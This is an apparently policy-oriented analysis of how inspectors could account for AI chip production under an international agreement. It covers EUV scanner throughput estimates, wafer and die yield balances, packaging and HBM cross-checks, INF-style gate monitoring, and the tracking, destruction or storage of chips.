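A ban on upgrades is harder to define. In *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades*, Wang (2026) reported in August that both companies were increasing equipment spending in China through 2027 to upgrade existing production lines. A company may need to replace a worn-out machine, but the replacement may be faster than the original. One of ASML's current EUV scanners prints 37 per cent more wafers an hour than the model before it, so a licence that allowed one new scanner for each old one would still let capacity grow. The licence would have to limit total throughput as well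 as the number of machines.

These licences would also make an incomplete register of machines, because they cover only equipment subject to US rules. A plant that bought a Chinese-built machine would generally not need a US licence.

### How many wafers a scanner can print

To use machines as a limit on chip production, inspectors have to convert the number of scanners into a number of wafers:

**Wafers a month = wafers per hour × hours in the month × availability ÷ exposures per wafer**

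"Wafers per hour" here means exposures per hour, because a wafer returns to the scanner for each layer that needs EUV. Availability is the share of time the scanner is fit to work. At 220 wafers an hour and 80 per cent availability, a scanner makes 126,720 exposures in 720 hours. If each wafer needs 13 exposures, that is about 9,700 finished wafers.

Throughput is the easiest of these numbers to find. ASML's annual report specifies 220 wafers an hour for its NXE:3800E scanner, although the chief executive says 230 in the same report. The previous model was rated at 160, and Tom's Hardware reports that a model due in early 2027 will reach 260. These are all rated speeds, and a layer that needs more light takes longer to print.

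Availability is less certain. ASML puts it at nearly 90 per cent for its High-NA scanners, which are newer and less mature than the standard ones, so 80 per cent may be too low for the latter. The number of exposures is the weakest input. It depends on the manufacturing process, and Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects $71 billion in revenue by 2030* says it rises with newer processes. The range of 10 to 20 below is an assumption:

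| Case | Wafers per hour | Availability | Exposures per wafer | Wafers a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 220 | 80% | 13 | 9,700 |
| Previous model | 160 | 80% | 13 | 7,100 |
| Chief executive's figure | 230 | 80% | 13 | 10,200 |
| Model due in 2027 | 260 | 80% | 13 | 11,500 |
| Higher availability | 220 | 90% | 13 | 11,000 |
| Fewer exposures | 220 | 80% | 10 | 12,700 |
| More exposures | 220 | 80% | 20 | 6,300 |
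| Lowest of each | 160 | 80% | 20 | 4,600 |
| Highest of each | 260 | 90% | 10 | 16,800 |

*Throughputs from ASML and Tom's Hardware. Calculated for a 720-hour month and rounded.*

The highest result is more than three and a half times the lowest. An outsider who knew only that a fab had 20 EUV scanners could estimate that it made between 92,000 and 337,000 wafers a month. This is a loose limit, and the other machines in the fab may keep production below even the lower figure.

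Inspectors with access to the fab could estimate its output much more accurately. They would know each scanner's model, and they could read the number of exposures from its logs instead of estimating speed and availability. They would still need to know the number of exposures per wafer, and a fab could hide many wafers by slightly overstating it. Suppose the logs show 2.6 million exposures in a month, and the fab declares 13 per wafer, which implies 200,000 wafers. If the process actually needs only 12, the fab made about 216,700 wafers, and each of the 16,700 undeclared ones could hold dozens of AI dies. Inspectors could check the declared number by counting the masks for each product, though fabs regard such details as valuable secrets.

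The same formula can be used to estimate roughly how many immersion scanners would replace one EUV scanner. ASML plans an immersion scanner that handles 330 wafers an hour. If it needed three exposures for each of the 13 EUV layers, or 39 in all, it could print those layers on about 4,900 wafers a month at 80 per cent availability. On these assumptions, two immersion scanners would replace one EUV scanner. The real number would be higher because the extra steps spoil more chips.

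#### Phone chips on the same machines

The formula counts wafers of every kind, and the scanners that print AI chips also print chips for phones. If a fab makes 200,000 wafers a month and 20,000 of them are for AI, a 10 per cent error in the total equals its entire AI output. Inspectors can therefore use the machine accounts to check that a party's declared production is physically possible, but they would have to track the wafers themselves to check that the fab used its scanners for the products it declared.

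### Upgrades, spare parts and second-hand machines

An upgrade raises output without adding a machine to the list. ASML has upgraded NXE:3800E scanners in customers' fabs to the full 220 wafers an hour, and it sells similar packages for both EUV and DUV machines. Its chief executive said in October 2026 that these upgrades provide "significant wafer capacity", according to dpa-AFX's *ASML Q3 Profit Surges, Lifts FY26 Outlook* (2026). If a party had 20 scanners and raised the output of each by 10 per cent, it would gain the equivalent of two more. Suppliers should have to report upgrades just as they report new machines.

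Hoarding spare parts is a slower way to gain capacity, but it is harder to detect. A fab could overstate its breakdowns and keep the extra parts until it had enough to repair an undeclared machine. The simplest safeguard would be for the supplier to take back each important old part before delivering its replacement. ASML already reuses 90 per cent of the parts returned to it, so it has a system for handling returns. Destroyed parts would need an exception, and inspectors would want to see the remains.

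Second-hand machines are probably the largest gap for older equipment. ASML sold 27 used lithography systems in 2025 and 38 in 2024, but many owners sell machines themselves. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, found cases of machines whose original manufacturers "had no idea where they were after multiple points of sale". According to Miller, as reported in Export Compliance Daily's *Regulators Could Mandate Location Tracking for Certain Chip Exports, Expert Says*, manufacturers have little reason to keep track because they often face no direct legal liability after several resales. Advanced equipment is hard to smuggle, but a chain of distributors can hide its final recipient.

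Miller expects governments to require location tracking, and many manufacturers can already track machines to some extent. A tracker would show that a machine had left its building. It would be less useful if someone had already taken the machine apart, and trackers on new machines would not help with machines that disappeared years ago.

*China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, in which Jacobs relays a Reuters investigation, reports that Chinese engineers building an EUV prototype used parts from older ASML machines bought on secondary markets. They also used parts from secondhand Nikon and Canon machines, often bought at online auctions. A register that dropped machines when their owners declared them scrap would not have covered these parts.

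### Chinese-built machines

ASML's sales, export licences and service logs do not cover scanners built in China. For those, inspectors would need declarations from the Chinese manufacturers and records from the companies that supply their lenses and lasers. The manufacturers can be obscure. A Reuters report in The Standard, *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (July 2026), identified the state-owned Shanghai Aishengna as the maker of China's first mass-produced immersion scanners. The company had no website and had published nothing about its work, but reporters could find its owners and address in corporate records.

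Aishengna reportedly planned to make about five scanners in 2026 and 20 in 2027, for customers including the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. A source told Reuters that the scanners needed more testing and were far from matching ASML's. China has also made simpler machines for years. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment claims that its "dry" DUV scanners, which work without the layer of water, have processed more than 10 million wafers, according to iXBT's *Китай представил новое поколение собственных литографических машин* (2026).

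#### The Chinese EUV effort

China has no EUV scanner that can make chips, as far as anyone has reported. Its most advanced known EUV machine is the prototype that Jacobs describes, which engineers completed in a secret laboratory in Shenzhen in early 2025. It can generate EUV light but has not yet produced a working chip. The official target for producing one is 2028, though people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. In October 2026 a Huawei executive, Richard Yu, confirmed that China was developing EUV equipment but gave no date, according to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026).

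Two start-ups have since shown parts of the technology:

- A Shanghai company, whose name appears in reports as Langdao Silex or Landau Flint, exhibited a prototype light source. *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026) says that its staff expect series production to take another three to five years.
- EUVIC Optics raised about $7 million in November to develop its own light source. iXBT's *На пути к передовому китайскому литографу* (2026) reports the founder's claim that the prototype is already good enough to inspect chips for defects and to develop light-sensitive coatings.

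Both are light sources rather than complete scanners. The Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims* reports that the Shanghai company claims an output of just over 15 watts, compared with roughly 500 in commercial machines. If throughput were proportional to power, a scanner with this source would expose about seven wafers an hour and complete fewer than 300 a month under the assumptions in the starting example. It would take more than 30 such machines to match one of ASML's.

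The experts in the Tribune's report doubt that China can build a viable EUV scanner within ten years. Their doubts are reasonable, because a scanner also needs extremely precise mirrors and must run reliably for long periods. IO+'s *China's all-or-nothing race for chip independence* (2025) notes that ASML took 18 years to get from its first demonstration to commercial machines. But ASML had to invent much of the technology, while the Shenzhen team includes former ASML engineers and had old machines to study.

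"Viable" also usually means commercially viable, which is a higher standard than a government would need to meet. IO+ points out that a machine that ruined four out of five chips would be useless to a business but might be acceptable to an army. The accounts should therefore include prototypes once they can print a wafer, even if they are unprofitable.

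## Production accounts from wafer to finished chip

The number of lithography scanners in a fab only sets an upper limit on how many chips it could make. To find out how many AI chips it actually made, inspectors would have to track the wafers through the fab and the dies through the packaging plant. Each plant could be a separate accounting area with its own material balance, much like a nuclear plant.

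Researchers agree more on the need to track chip production than on how to do it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying AI agreements. Six include some tracking of chip production, but only three include fab inspections. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that inspectors audit a fab's inventory and check its claimed capacity, but leaves the details of production tracking to future work.

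### What a fab would count

A fab takes roughly three months to turn a blank wafer into a finished one, moving wafers between machines in closed boxes of 25. Some wafers break or go wrong on the way, and the fab scraps them. It then tests every die on the rest. Here is an invented month at a fab that starts 10,000 AI wafers:

| Entry | Wafers in process | Good dies | Rejected dies |
|---|---|---|---|
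| Opening stock | 30,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Wafers started | +10,000 | | |
| Wafers scrapped before testing | −200 | | |
| Wafers finished and dies tested | −9,800 | +370,440 | +246,960 |
| Dies shipped to packaging | | −360,440 | |
| Rejects destroyed | | | −236,960 |
| **Closing stock** | **30,000** | **20,000** | **50,000** |

*Assumes 63 dies on each wafer and a yield of 60 per cent.*

The 200 scrapped wafers need as much attention as the finished ones, because if the fab had finished them and recorded them as scrap, it would have about 7,600 good dies that don't appear in its books.

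The wafers in process are hard to count because the factory holds 30,000 of them and runs day and night. Baker cites an IAEA estimate that a full inventory check at a large nuclear plant can take up to ten inspectors one to two weeks, and such a check usually involves shutting the plant down. A fab that stopped for ten days would lose more than 3,000 wafers of output. Baker roughly estimates that chip inspections would cost about as much as nuclear ones, assuming that inspectors can verify a fab's output without interrupting production. Otherwise, Baker warns, the costs could be much higher. A fab's software already tracks its boxes of wafers, so inspectors could probably select boxes from its records and check them while production continued.

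The parties would also have to agree on where the fab's account ends. Fabs often send whole tested wafers to the packaging plant, with a map showing which dies work, and the plant cuts them into dies. The rejects then travel with the good dies, so the packaging plant has to account for both.

### How many dies fit on a wafer

An outsider who knows the size of a die can estimate how many fit on a wafer:

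**Dies per wafer ≈ πd²/4S − πd/√(2S)**

Here d is the wafer's diameter and S is the die's area. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area. The second subtracts the dies that would hang over the round edge, by dividing the wafer's circumference by the diagonal of a square die. For a 300 mm wafer and an 814 mm² die, the size of the one in Nvidia's H100, the formula gives 86.8 − 23.4, or about 63. For a 100 mm² phone chip, it gives about 640.

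Inspectors inside a fab could count the dies on a wafer instead of using the formula, so the fab's operator could hardly lie about the number for long.

### Why yield is the weak number

Yield is much easier to misstate. At 10,000 wafers a month, the fab makes 630,000 dies, good and bad. If 60 per cent of them work and the fab declares 50 per cent, it hides 63,000 good dies a month, even if all its other figures are true.

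Inspectors can't simply reject a low figure, because yields vary a great deal for honest reasons. Defects land more or less at random, and a large die is more likely to catch one than a small die. In a simple textbook model, the share of dies without a defect is:

**Yield = e^(−D × S)**

D is the number of defects per square centimetre, and S is the area of the die in square centimetres. With 0.10 defects per cm², only 44 per cent of the 814 mm² dies would be free of defects. If the fab cut defects to 0.07 per cm², the share would rise to 57 per cent. The same improvement would raise the phone chip's yield only from 90 to 93 per cent. A new manufacturing process can improve this much as engineers learn to run it, so last month's yield does not reliably predict this month's.

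The model does allow a check on the share of AI dies that a fab declares free of defects. If the fab makes phone chips with the same process and reports that 93 per cent of them are free of defects, the process produces about 0.073 defects per cm², and about 55 per cent of the AI dies should be free of defects. The fab would need to explain a declared figure of 40 per cent. But the check is imprecise, because if the true figure for phone chips were 92 or 94 per cent, the prediction for AI dies would be 51 or 60 per cent.

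Small errors also add up if they always go in the same direction. A fab that understated its yield by three percentage points would hide 18,900 dies a month, or about 454,000 over two years. That is enough for some 227,000 chips with two dies each, and Baker and colleagues suggest hundreds of thousands of chips as a practical threshold for verification. Inspectors would therefore have to add up the differences over several years as well as check each month's balance.

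Counting rejected dies is a better check on the declared yield than any model. Suppose the fab has to keep every rejected die until inspectors have counted it. If it declares a yield of 50 per cent for a month, it should have 315,000 rejects, but if the true yield was 60 per cent, it will have only 252,000. To hide the difference, it would have to add 63,000 fake dies. Inspectors would miss pieces of blank silicon if they only weighed the rejects quickly, but would spot them under a microscope.

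### Partly defective dies and recovered rejects

Many dies have defects but are still usable, because designers expect defects and include spare circuits. The H100's die has 144 processing blocks, and Nvidia sells it with 132 of them switched on in the main version and 114 in a slower one. A die with a few faulty blocks can therefore still become an H100. The simple model counts each die as either good or bad, so it underestimates commercial yields.

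A fab can also hide dies by choosing which ones to count as good. Suppose that 60 per cent of the 630,000 dies meet the standard for the best product, 15 per cent are good enough only for a slower one, and 25 per cent are unusable. A fab that counts only the first group as good leaves 94,500 usable dies among its rejects. If each runs at 70 per cent of the speed of a top-grade die, together they match the computing power of about 66,000 top-grade dies, slightly more than the fab could hide by understating its yield by ten percentage points.

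A fab could also get usable dies counted as rejects by making its tests too strict. For example, it might fail every die that can't run at an unnecessarily high speed, and its test log would still be accurate. Inspectors would need to agree in advance on a minimum standard for a usable die, then retest some of the rejects against it.

The simplest rule would be to record every die that can do useful AI work, along with its grade. Slower products should stay in the accounts even if they fall below the threshold for declaring a finished chip, since a buyer could make up for their lower speed by using more of them. Inspectors would also want to know whether the manufacturer switched off blocks on the slower dies permanently or only in software, since somebody may be able to reverse a software change.

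Honest fabs also recover rejects. A die may fail because of a dirty contact in the tester and pass the second time, or a customer may launch a cheaper product that can use dies it previously refused. The accounts would need an entry that moves a die from the rejects back to the good stock, like the entries made at the Japanese plant when it recovered plutonium from retained waste. Otherwise, a recovered die would appear in the good stock with no recorded source. But the entry would also let a fab build up a large reserve of "rejects" and recover them all just before leaving the agreement, so inspectors would want to limit how long it could keep them.

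### What a packaging plant would count

The packaging plant has to balance dies and memory together. Nvidia's B200 joins two processor dies and eight stacks of HBM. If the plant receives the 360,440 dies that the fab shipped, its month might look like this:

| Entry | Dies | HBM stacks | Finished chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 5,000 | 40,000 | 8,000 |
| Received | +360,440 | +1,450,000 | |
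| Damaged before assembly | −440 | −2,000 | |
| Used in packages that passed | −342,000 | −1,368,000 | +171,000 |
| Used in packages that failed | −18,000 | −72,000 | |
| Shipped | | | −170,000 |
| **Closing stock** | **5,000** | **48,000** | **9,000** |

*Invented figures. The plant starts 180,000 packages and 95 per cent pass the final test.*

The plant could also lie about its yield, but it would gain less than the fab would. A one-point lie could hide 1,800 chips a month at the plant, compared with about 6,200 dies, or enough for 3,100 chips, at the fab. Packages are also much easier to check than loose dies, because they are bigger and each has its own number.

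If a package fails because one of its memory stacks is faulty, the plant may be able to switch that stack off and sell the chip with less memory.

### Checking one company's records against another's

Dies that a fab hides by understating its yield are useless until somebody packages them. Packaging a chip like the B200 takes memory, packaging materials and time on specialised machines. Other companies supply most of these and keep their own records.

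Suppose a party declares that its fab finished 10,000 wafers and that half the dies worked. That makes 315,000 good dies, or enough for 157,500 B200s. In fact 60 per cent worked, and the party secretly packages the extra dies at the same plant. Inspectors compare its declaration with four sets of records:

| Record | Expected from the declaration | Found | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers delivered to the fab | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
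| Dies that passed, from the test logs | 315,000 | 378,000 | 63,000 |
| HBM stacks delivered to the plant | 1,260,000 | 1,512,000 | 252,000 |
| Package substrates delivered to the plant | 157,500 | 189,000 | 31,500 |

*Invented figures. For simplicity, the plant spoils nothing and its stocks do not change.*

The wafer deliveries match the party's account, because the party told the truth about its wafers. The test logs show the lie directly, but the fab keeps those logs and has a motive to alter them. The memory deliveries are better evidence, because a different company recorded them. Koopmanschap and Barten name only three producers of HBM: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

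An excess of 252,000 stacks doesn't prove that the plant made 31,500 secret chips. The plant may be building up a reserve, which inspectors can ask to count. It may also have spoiled more stacks than expected, or used some in another product. Even chips with the same processor die can use different numbers of stacks, since the original H100 has five and the H200 has six. Inspectors would have to know which products the plant made to work out how much memory it should have used.

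If the memory records were accurate to within 2 per cent, the party could hide about 25,000 stacks, enough for 3,150 chips with 6,300 dies. The records would then be about as useful as knowing the fab's yield to within one percentage point, and using them would not require trusting the fab.

Packaging capacity is a looser check. The plant assembles packages on 300 mm wafers or similar panels, so the dies-per-wafer formula also applies. If the area under each chip's dies and memory is 2,500 mm², about 15 packages fit on a wafer. A plant that can process 13,000 such wafers a month could start up to 195,000 packages. The declared total was 157,500, which left more than enough capacity for the 31,500 hidden packages. This check would catch the party only if the declared packages nearly filled the plant's capacity.

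Capacity still helps inspectors narrow down where to look. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, TSMC dominates the advanced packaging used in frontier AI chips, and no alternative has comparable scale or yield. Most hidden dies would therefore have to pass through a plant inspectors already knew about, or wait until someone built another.

A party could get around these checks by storing the hidden dies and buying no extra memory until it was ready to break the agreement, or by switching to a design without HBM. In either case, inspectors comparing memory deliveries with finished chips would see nothing wrong, so they would still need to count the rejects at the fab.

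The comparison also depends on the companies being independent. TSMC is Taiwanese, while two of the memory makers are South Korean and the third is American, so a false declaration about TSMC's output would need help from companies in other countries. If one government controlled the fab, the memory maker and the packaging plant, it could order all three to submit matching false records. Keeping those records consistent across thousands of deliveries would be hard, but inspectors should still take some measurements of their own.

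### Instruments, purchases and hidden rooms

Baker proposes physical checks to detect whether a declared fab makes more chips than it reports. Inspectors could install instruments on the chip-making machines or the power supply, monitor what the fab buys, look for secret rooms, and watch the perimeter and gates.

#### Instruments

A counter on a scanner would record how many times it exposed a wafer, which helps to catch a fab that starts more wafers than it declares. The counter wouldn't show how many of the dies worked. Inspectors could count working dies better by putting instruments on the testing machines to record the results before the fab could edit them. Even then, the fab could use an undeclared machine to retest dies recorded as failed.

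The fab could also tamper with the instruments. Nuclear inspectors guard against this by sealing their equipment so they can tell whether anyone has opened it, authenticating the data it sends, and testing it with reference materials. A fab would probably accept a sealed counter more readily than a device that records how it makes its chips, because those records could leak some of its most valuable secrets.

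Power meters seem less promising. A fab has to keep its air clean and its machines at a steady temperature whatever it is making, so its electricity use is a poor guide to its output, though a much better guide to whether it is running at all. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) includes electricity monitoring and satellite images among the ways to verify that a fab has shut down.

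Several plans include shutting down production as a fallback. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would halt AI chip production wherever inspectors can't track it, and Koopmanschap and Barten consider the production side of an agreement manageable partly because production could stop in the worst case. But a fab that had to stop making AI chips could go on making phone chips, and its power use would hardly change, so inspectors would still have to examine the wafers. Wasil and colleagues suggest sampling chips partway through production to check that they have the required features. The same samples would show whether a wafer recorded as phone chips contained them.

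#### Purchases

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests controlling silicon wafers as well as chip-making machines. Scher and Thiergart are less sure about tracking raw materials, because it is unclear whether any are specific enough to AI. Their doubt seems justified for wafers, because fabs use the same blank wafers for AI chips, phone chips and many other products. Wafer purchases can therefore show that a fab is making too many chips in total, but not which kinds it is making.

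Fabs also use many wafers to test their machines, and they can polish and reuse some of them. If a fab recorded 1,000 production wafers a month as test wafers, its purchases would still match its books, and it would gain about 38,000 undeclared good dies a month at a yield of 60 per cent. Masks are more informative than wafers because each chip design needs its own set. A fab that bought or made a set of masks for an undeclared AI chip would have to explain why.

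Purchase records have exposed false explanations before. Baker quotes an IAEA report on Syria, which the IAEA concluded had very likely tried to build a secret reactor. Syria had to explain why its atomic energy agency bought large quantities of the mineral barite between 2002 and 2006. It said the barite was for shielding radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents gave the purpose as acid filtration. The Syrian agency asked the supplier to stop deliveries after the suspected reactor building was destroyed. None of this proved that there had been a reactor.

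#### Hidden rooms

A fab could truthfully declare its visible machines and hide others in a room that doesn't appear on the plans. Wasil and colleagues name concealed manufacturing capability as the main way to evade fab inspections. They suggest estimating a fab's maximum output from its floor area or its number of lithography machines, but this only works if inspectors have found all the floors and machines.

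The IAEA deals with the same problem by requiring states to submit the floor plans of nuclear plants. Its inspectors check the plans during and after construction by eye, with simple measuring tools and with satellite images. They sometimes use equipment that can detect alterations to a room or nearby underground rooms. Scher and colleagues point out that the agency also publishes guidelines for designing plants that are easy to inspect. A new fab could follow similar guidelines and have, for example, a single loading dock for finished wafers.

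Existing fabs would be harder to check because they are huge, and whole floors above and below the cleanroom hold pumps, pipes and air-handling equipment. A production line would still be difficult to hide there because it would need scanners and dozens of other kinds of machine. A testing room would be much easier to hide, and a fab that lies about its yield might need only a few hidden testing machines.

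### Watching the gates

Baker's most intrusive proposal is to station inspectors permanently outside the fab. The United States and the Soviet Union did this at missile factories after signing the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a whole class of missiles. *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, part of an official history on the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) website, describes how it worked.

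Each side could keep up to 30 inspectors at one of the other side's plants, day and night, for up to 13 years. They could watch the exits and patrol the perimeter but not enter the plant. American inspectors arrived in July 1988 at Votkinsk, a Soviet city then closed to outsiders, and Soviet inspectors arrived the same day at Magna, Utah.

Votkinsk was hard to monitor because the plant had made the banned SS-20 missile and was still making the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The two had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters on similar railcars. One of the few clear differences was the length of the second stage, which was 2.87 metres on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the SS-25. American inspectors could therefore weigh and measure the railcars, and later X-ray them to measure the second stage inside. Eight times a year, they could also have a canister opened and look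 at the missile.

Engineers installed the final equipment for the X-ray system in January 1990, a year and a half after the inspectors arrived. Soviet officials then objected to details such as how the Americans would store the data. On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile came out of the plant, and the Soviets would not let the inspectors scan it. The two sides kept it in a building under American observation for eight days. Then, according to FAS, the Soviets took it away unscanned, and two more missiles left the same day without an X-ray. The inspectors were able to open the first canister and measure the other railcars by hand. After the US Secretary of State protested, experts from both countries spent five days at the plant and agreed on changes to the procedure, and the system was working by the end of March.

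Parties to a chip agreement could expect similar arguments. The two governments had already signed a detailed memorandum in December 1989, which according to FAS covered the exits, the patrols, the measurements and the X-ray system itself, but they still disagreed about how to use the equipment. The American mission at Votkinsk nevertheless continued beyond its 13 years because of START, the treaty on long-range missiles, according to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*.

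#### Could it work for dies?

Missiles are large, so the inspectors could ignore almost everything smaller. According to FAS, Soviet inspectors at Magna examined vehicles carrying missile stages and any cargo the Americans declared to be more than 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres in diameter. A container just under that limit has enough volume for more than 4 million bare dies, or over five years of hidden output at 63,000 a month.

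An 814 mm² die at full wafer thickness weighs about 1.5 grams, so a thousand weigh 1.5 kg and would fit in a handbag, even with some padding. To stop them at the gate, inspectors would have to search every worker, parcel, rubbish bin and delivery van, every day. They might manage this against a few thieves, because workers already have to change their clothes to enter a cleanroom. A government that controlled the fab would have many more ways to get dies out, including a tunnel. Baker notes that the rules at the missile plants covered such routes by banning open underground passages and requiring advance notice of helicopters and cranes.

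Gate monitoring would work better against large objects. A scanner arrives in many truckloads, so inspectors at the gate would have a good chance of noticing an undeclared one. They could also open some of the boxes in the fab's ordinary shipments, as they opened missile canisters. A fab that ships 9,800 wafers a month in boxes of 25 sends out only 392 boxes.

Inspectors would then have to tell AI wafers from others. Scher and colleagues warn that it is hard to judge what a chip does from the outside. Inspectors could identify a finished AI chip by its HBM, but the packaging plant adds that only after the wafer leaves the fab. Die size would help, since a wafer with 63 large dies looks very different from one with 640 small ones. But some AI chips use small dies. AMD's MI300X, for instance, divides its computing among eight of them, so inspectors would need to compare such wafers with the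 declared design.

Dies smuggled out of the fab would still have to enter a packaging plant. Inspectors could also watch the plant's gate and compare each delivery with the fab's shipping records, although a bag of dies is as easy to smuggle in as out. Finished chips are larger and harder to carry away in quantity. A secret packaging plant would avoid these checks, but to make chips like the B200, it would need eight stacks of HBM for every two dies.

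## Following chips through shipment, use, repair and destruction

A fab or packaging plant writes its own production records, but a shipment involves at least two companies. The sender reports what it dispatched and the receiver reports what arrived, so inspectors can compare the two reports every time a chip moves to a server maker, data centre, repairer or disposal site.

### Matching shipments

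For each shipment, the sender would file a list of chip identifiers. The receiver would scan the chips that arrived and file its own list. A chip on both lists would move to the receiver's account. A chip only on the sender's list would stay in the sender's account, and the entry would remain open. A chip only on the receiver's list would also need explaining, even if the totals agree, because a worker may have packed the wrong tray or somebody may have swapped a new chip for an old one.

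Most open entries are innocent, because the chips are still on their way. The packaging plant in the earlier example ships 170,000 chips a month, so if deliveries take ten days, about 57,000 of its chips are in transit at any time. If the accounts recorded only totals, a party could falsely claim that deliveries took 15 days and permanently keep the extra 28,000 chips that this would imply. Each new shipment would cover for the one before. With identifiers, every chip has its own deadline, and inspectors can respond according to how long an entry has been open:

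| Days since dispatch | Response |
|---|---|
| Up to 14 | None, since the chips are probably in transit |
| 15 to 30 | The sender and receiver each explain the delay |
| 31 to 60 | Inspectors check both sites and the carrier's records |
| More than 60 | The chips count as missing |

*Illustrative limits.*

A missing chip should still count towards the total of the party that last held it. Otherwise a government could report 500 chips lost every month and remove 6,000 a year from its accounts.

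### A ledger with 400 chips missing

Here is an invented batch of 100,000 chips. A server maker receives them from a packaging plant and builds them into servers for several data centres. Some months later, the operators and repairers count what they have:

| Entry | Chips | Missing since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| Shipped by the packaging plant | 100,000 | |
| Received by the server maker | 99,940 | 60 |
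| Installed in data centres | 97,500 | |
| Spare | 1,400 | |
| In repair | 700 | |
| **Found in total** | **99,600** | **340** |

The 60 chips disappeared between the plant and the server maker, and the 340 after the server maker had accepted them. Inspectors should keep the two figures separate, because different companies have to explain them.

For the 60 missing chips, they would first check the scans and camera footage from the plant's loading dock, which might show whether the chips ever left. They would also check whether the server maker paid for 100,000 chips or 99,940, since few companies would pay in full for goods they never received. The chips' identifiers may help too. If all 60 come from the same few boxes, the carrier may have lost those boxes. If they are scattered across the shipment, the server maker may have failed to scan them, and they will then turn up inside its servers.

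Inspectors would look up which server each of the 340 missing chips was in. Suppose each server holds eight chips. If 336 of the missing chips belonged to 42 complete servers, that would suggest that someone lost or diverted a consignment. If the missing chips came from hundreds of different servers, poor repair records would be a more likely explanation. If the server maker said that 210 of the chips failed its tests and never went into a server, it would have to produce those chips or proof of their destruction, and inspectors would still have to find the other 130.

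They should also question the chips that the companies claim to have found. They can look at the 1,400 spares on the shelf, but the chips in repair may be spread over several workshops. A simple formula shows whether 700 is a plausible number:

**Chips in repair = failures per day × average days in repair**

If a repair takes 30 days, 700 chips in repair means about 23 failures a day, or 8,500 a year, which is 8.7 per cent of the installed chips. If the annual failure rate in the data centres' maintenance logs is only 3 per cent, about 240 chips should be in repair. The other 460 would need an explanation, and that is more than the 340 chips the companies admit are missing.

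A gap of 400 in 100,000 is only 0.4 per cent, but it would matter if it were typical. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre GPUs in 2023. At the same rate, about 16,000 would be missing, and they want verification to cover quantities in the "thousands of chips". An inspectorate would therefore have to resolve most discrepancies instead of accepting a fixed percentage as normal.

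### Ordinary reasons for missing chips

Failed chips would probably cause the most paperwork. A data centre with 100,000 chips would replace about eight a day if 3 per cent failed each year, and about 25 a day if 9 per cent did. A technician who forgets to record a replacement creates two errors, because the register still lists the failed chip in the server and the new one on the shelf. If technicians forgot to record one replacement in 50, the register would gain between 120 and 360 wrong entries a year from that site.

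Repairs can also move chips between countries. A manufacturer may send the customer a replacement immediately, then repair the faulty chip and supply it to someone else. The accounts need an entry for each of these movements, or there will be no record of how the repaired chip reached its new owner.

Nvidia says it does not support or repair restricted products, as Maruccia reported in *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*. This policy makes smuggled chips less useful, but it also means they never go back to a workshop where someone would read their identifiers. An inspectorate might prefer repairers to accept every chip and report any that came from somewhere it should not have been.

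Other errors come from ordinary business:

- A server maker's invoice lists servers instead of chips. If a clerk enters 50 eight-chip servers as 50 chips, the total is 350 too low.
- A leasing company moves its chips to a customer abroad. If the new holder does not report them, they stay in the first country's accounts.
- A distributor re-exports chips that it imported legally. The original exporter's records still give the distributor's country as the destination.
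- An operator sells its old chips in small lots, and the buyers do not know they have to report them.
- A server's main board fails, and technicians move its eight working chips to other machines. If they then record the whole server as scrapped, eight working chips disappear from the accounts.
- A recycler buys old servers by weight and shreds them without reading any identifiers.

Inspectors can correct most of these errors by finding the chips. But if chips are scrapped without a record, inspectors have nothing left to identify and can't tell a recycler's honest mistake from a diversion.

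### Destroying chips or storing them

Supervised destruction would avoid this problem. The holder would list the chips it wanted to destroy, and inspectors would read their identifiers while the chips could still respond. For chips too broken to respond, inspectors would have to rely on the package markings and open a few packages to check for real dies. They would then keep all the chips in view or in a sealed container until shredding.

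The shredder has to break the silicon itself, because if it only snapped the circuit board, someone could recover the dies and package them again. The memory stacks need to be destroyed too, since a secret packaging plant would be short of them. The inspectors and the holder would then both sign the list, and the chips would no longer count toward the party's total.

Destruction is expensive if the chips still have commercial value. Destroying 100,000 H100s would write off $3 billion at $30,000 each, the figure Baker and colleagues use to estimate replacement costs. A government might also fear that its rivals would leave the agreement after it had destroyed its own chips.

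The chips' owner might find storage easier to accept, because it would get the chips back if the agreement collapsed. Inspectors could seal the chips in a warehouse that lacks the power and cooling to run them, and return from time to time to count them. But storage also makes a collapse more dangerous, because a party with an empty data centre ready could seize 100,000 stored chips and start using them fairly quickly. Inspectors would know about the seizure but might not be able to stop it.

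The stored chips would become commercially obsolete before they became harmless. If the price of computing power halves every two and a half years, after ten years a new set of chips with the same total speed would cost a sixteenth as much, and few businesses would want the old ones. But if better algorithms also halve the computing needed for a given result every two years, 100,000 old chips could by then do what 3.2 million can do today. Storing chips until they are obsolete therefore suits an agreement that limits each party's share of the world's computing power, but is much less suitable for one that tries to prevent a particular AI capability.

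### Following a sample of chips

Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors verify the locations and owners of random samples of AI chips, from manufacture to destruction, rather than trace every chip themselves. This is meant to show that nobody has assembled many chips into an undeclared cluster. Inspectors would confirm the declared locations, perhaps with the help of cameras and identifiers that are hard to fake.

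Inspectors might draw 1,000 identifiers from a year's production, ask who holds each chip, and then trace every transfer back to the packaging plant. They should draw a new sample each time, because a party that knew which chips were being followed could take good care of those and divert others.

Baker and colleagues consider this mechanism less technically demanding than the other methods they discuss for monitoring chips with separate devices. An alternative is to build servers that resist tampering and block prohibited work, so that a hidden cluster would be useless. But making the hardware tamper-proof enough is a major technical challenge.

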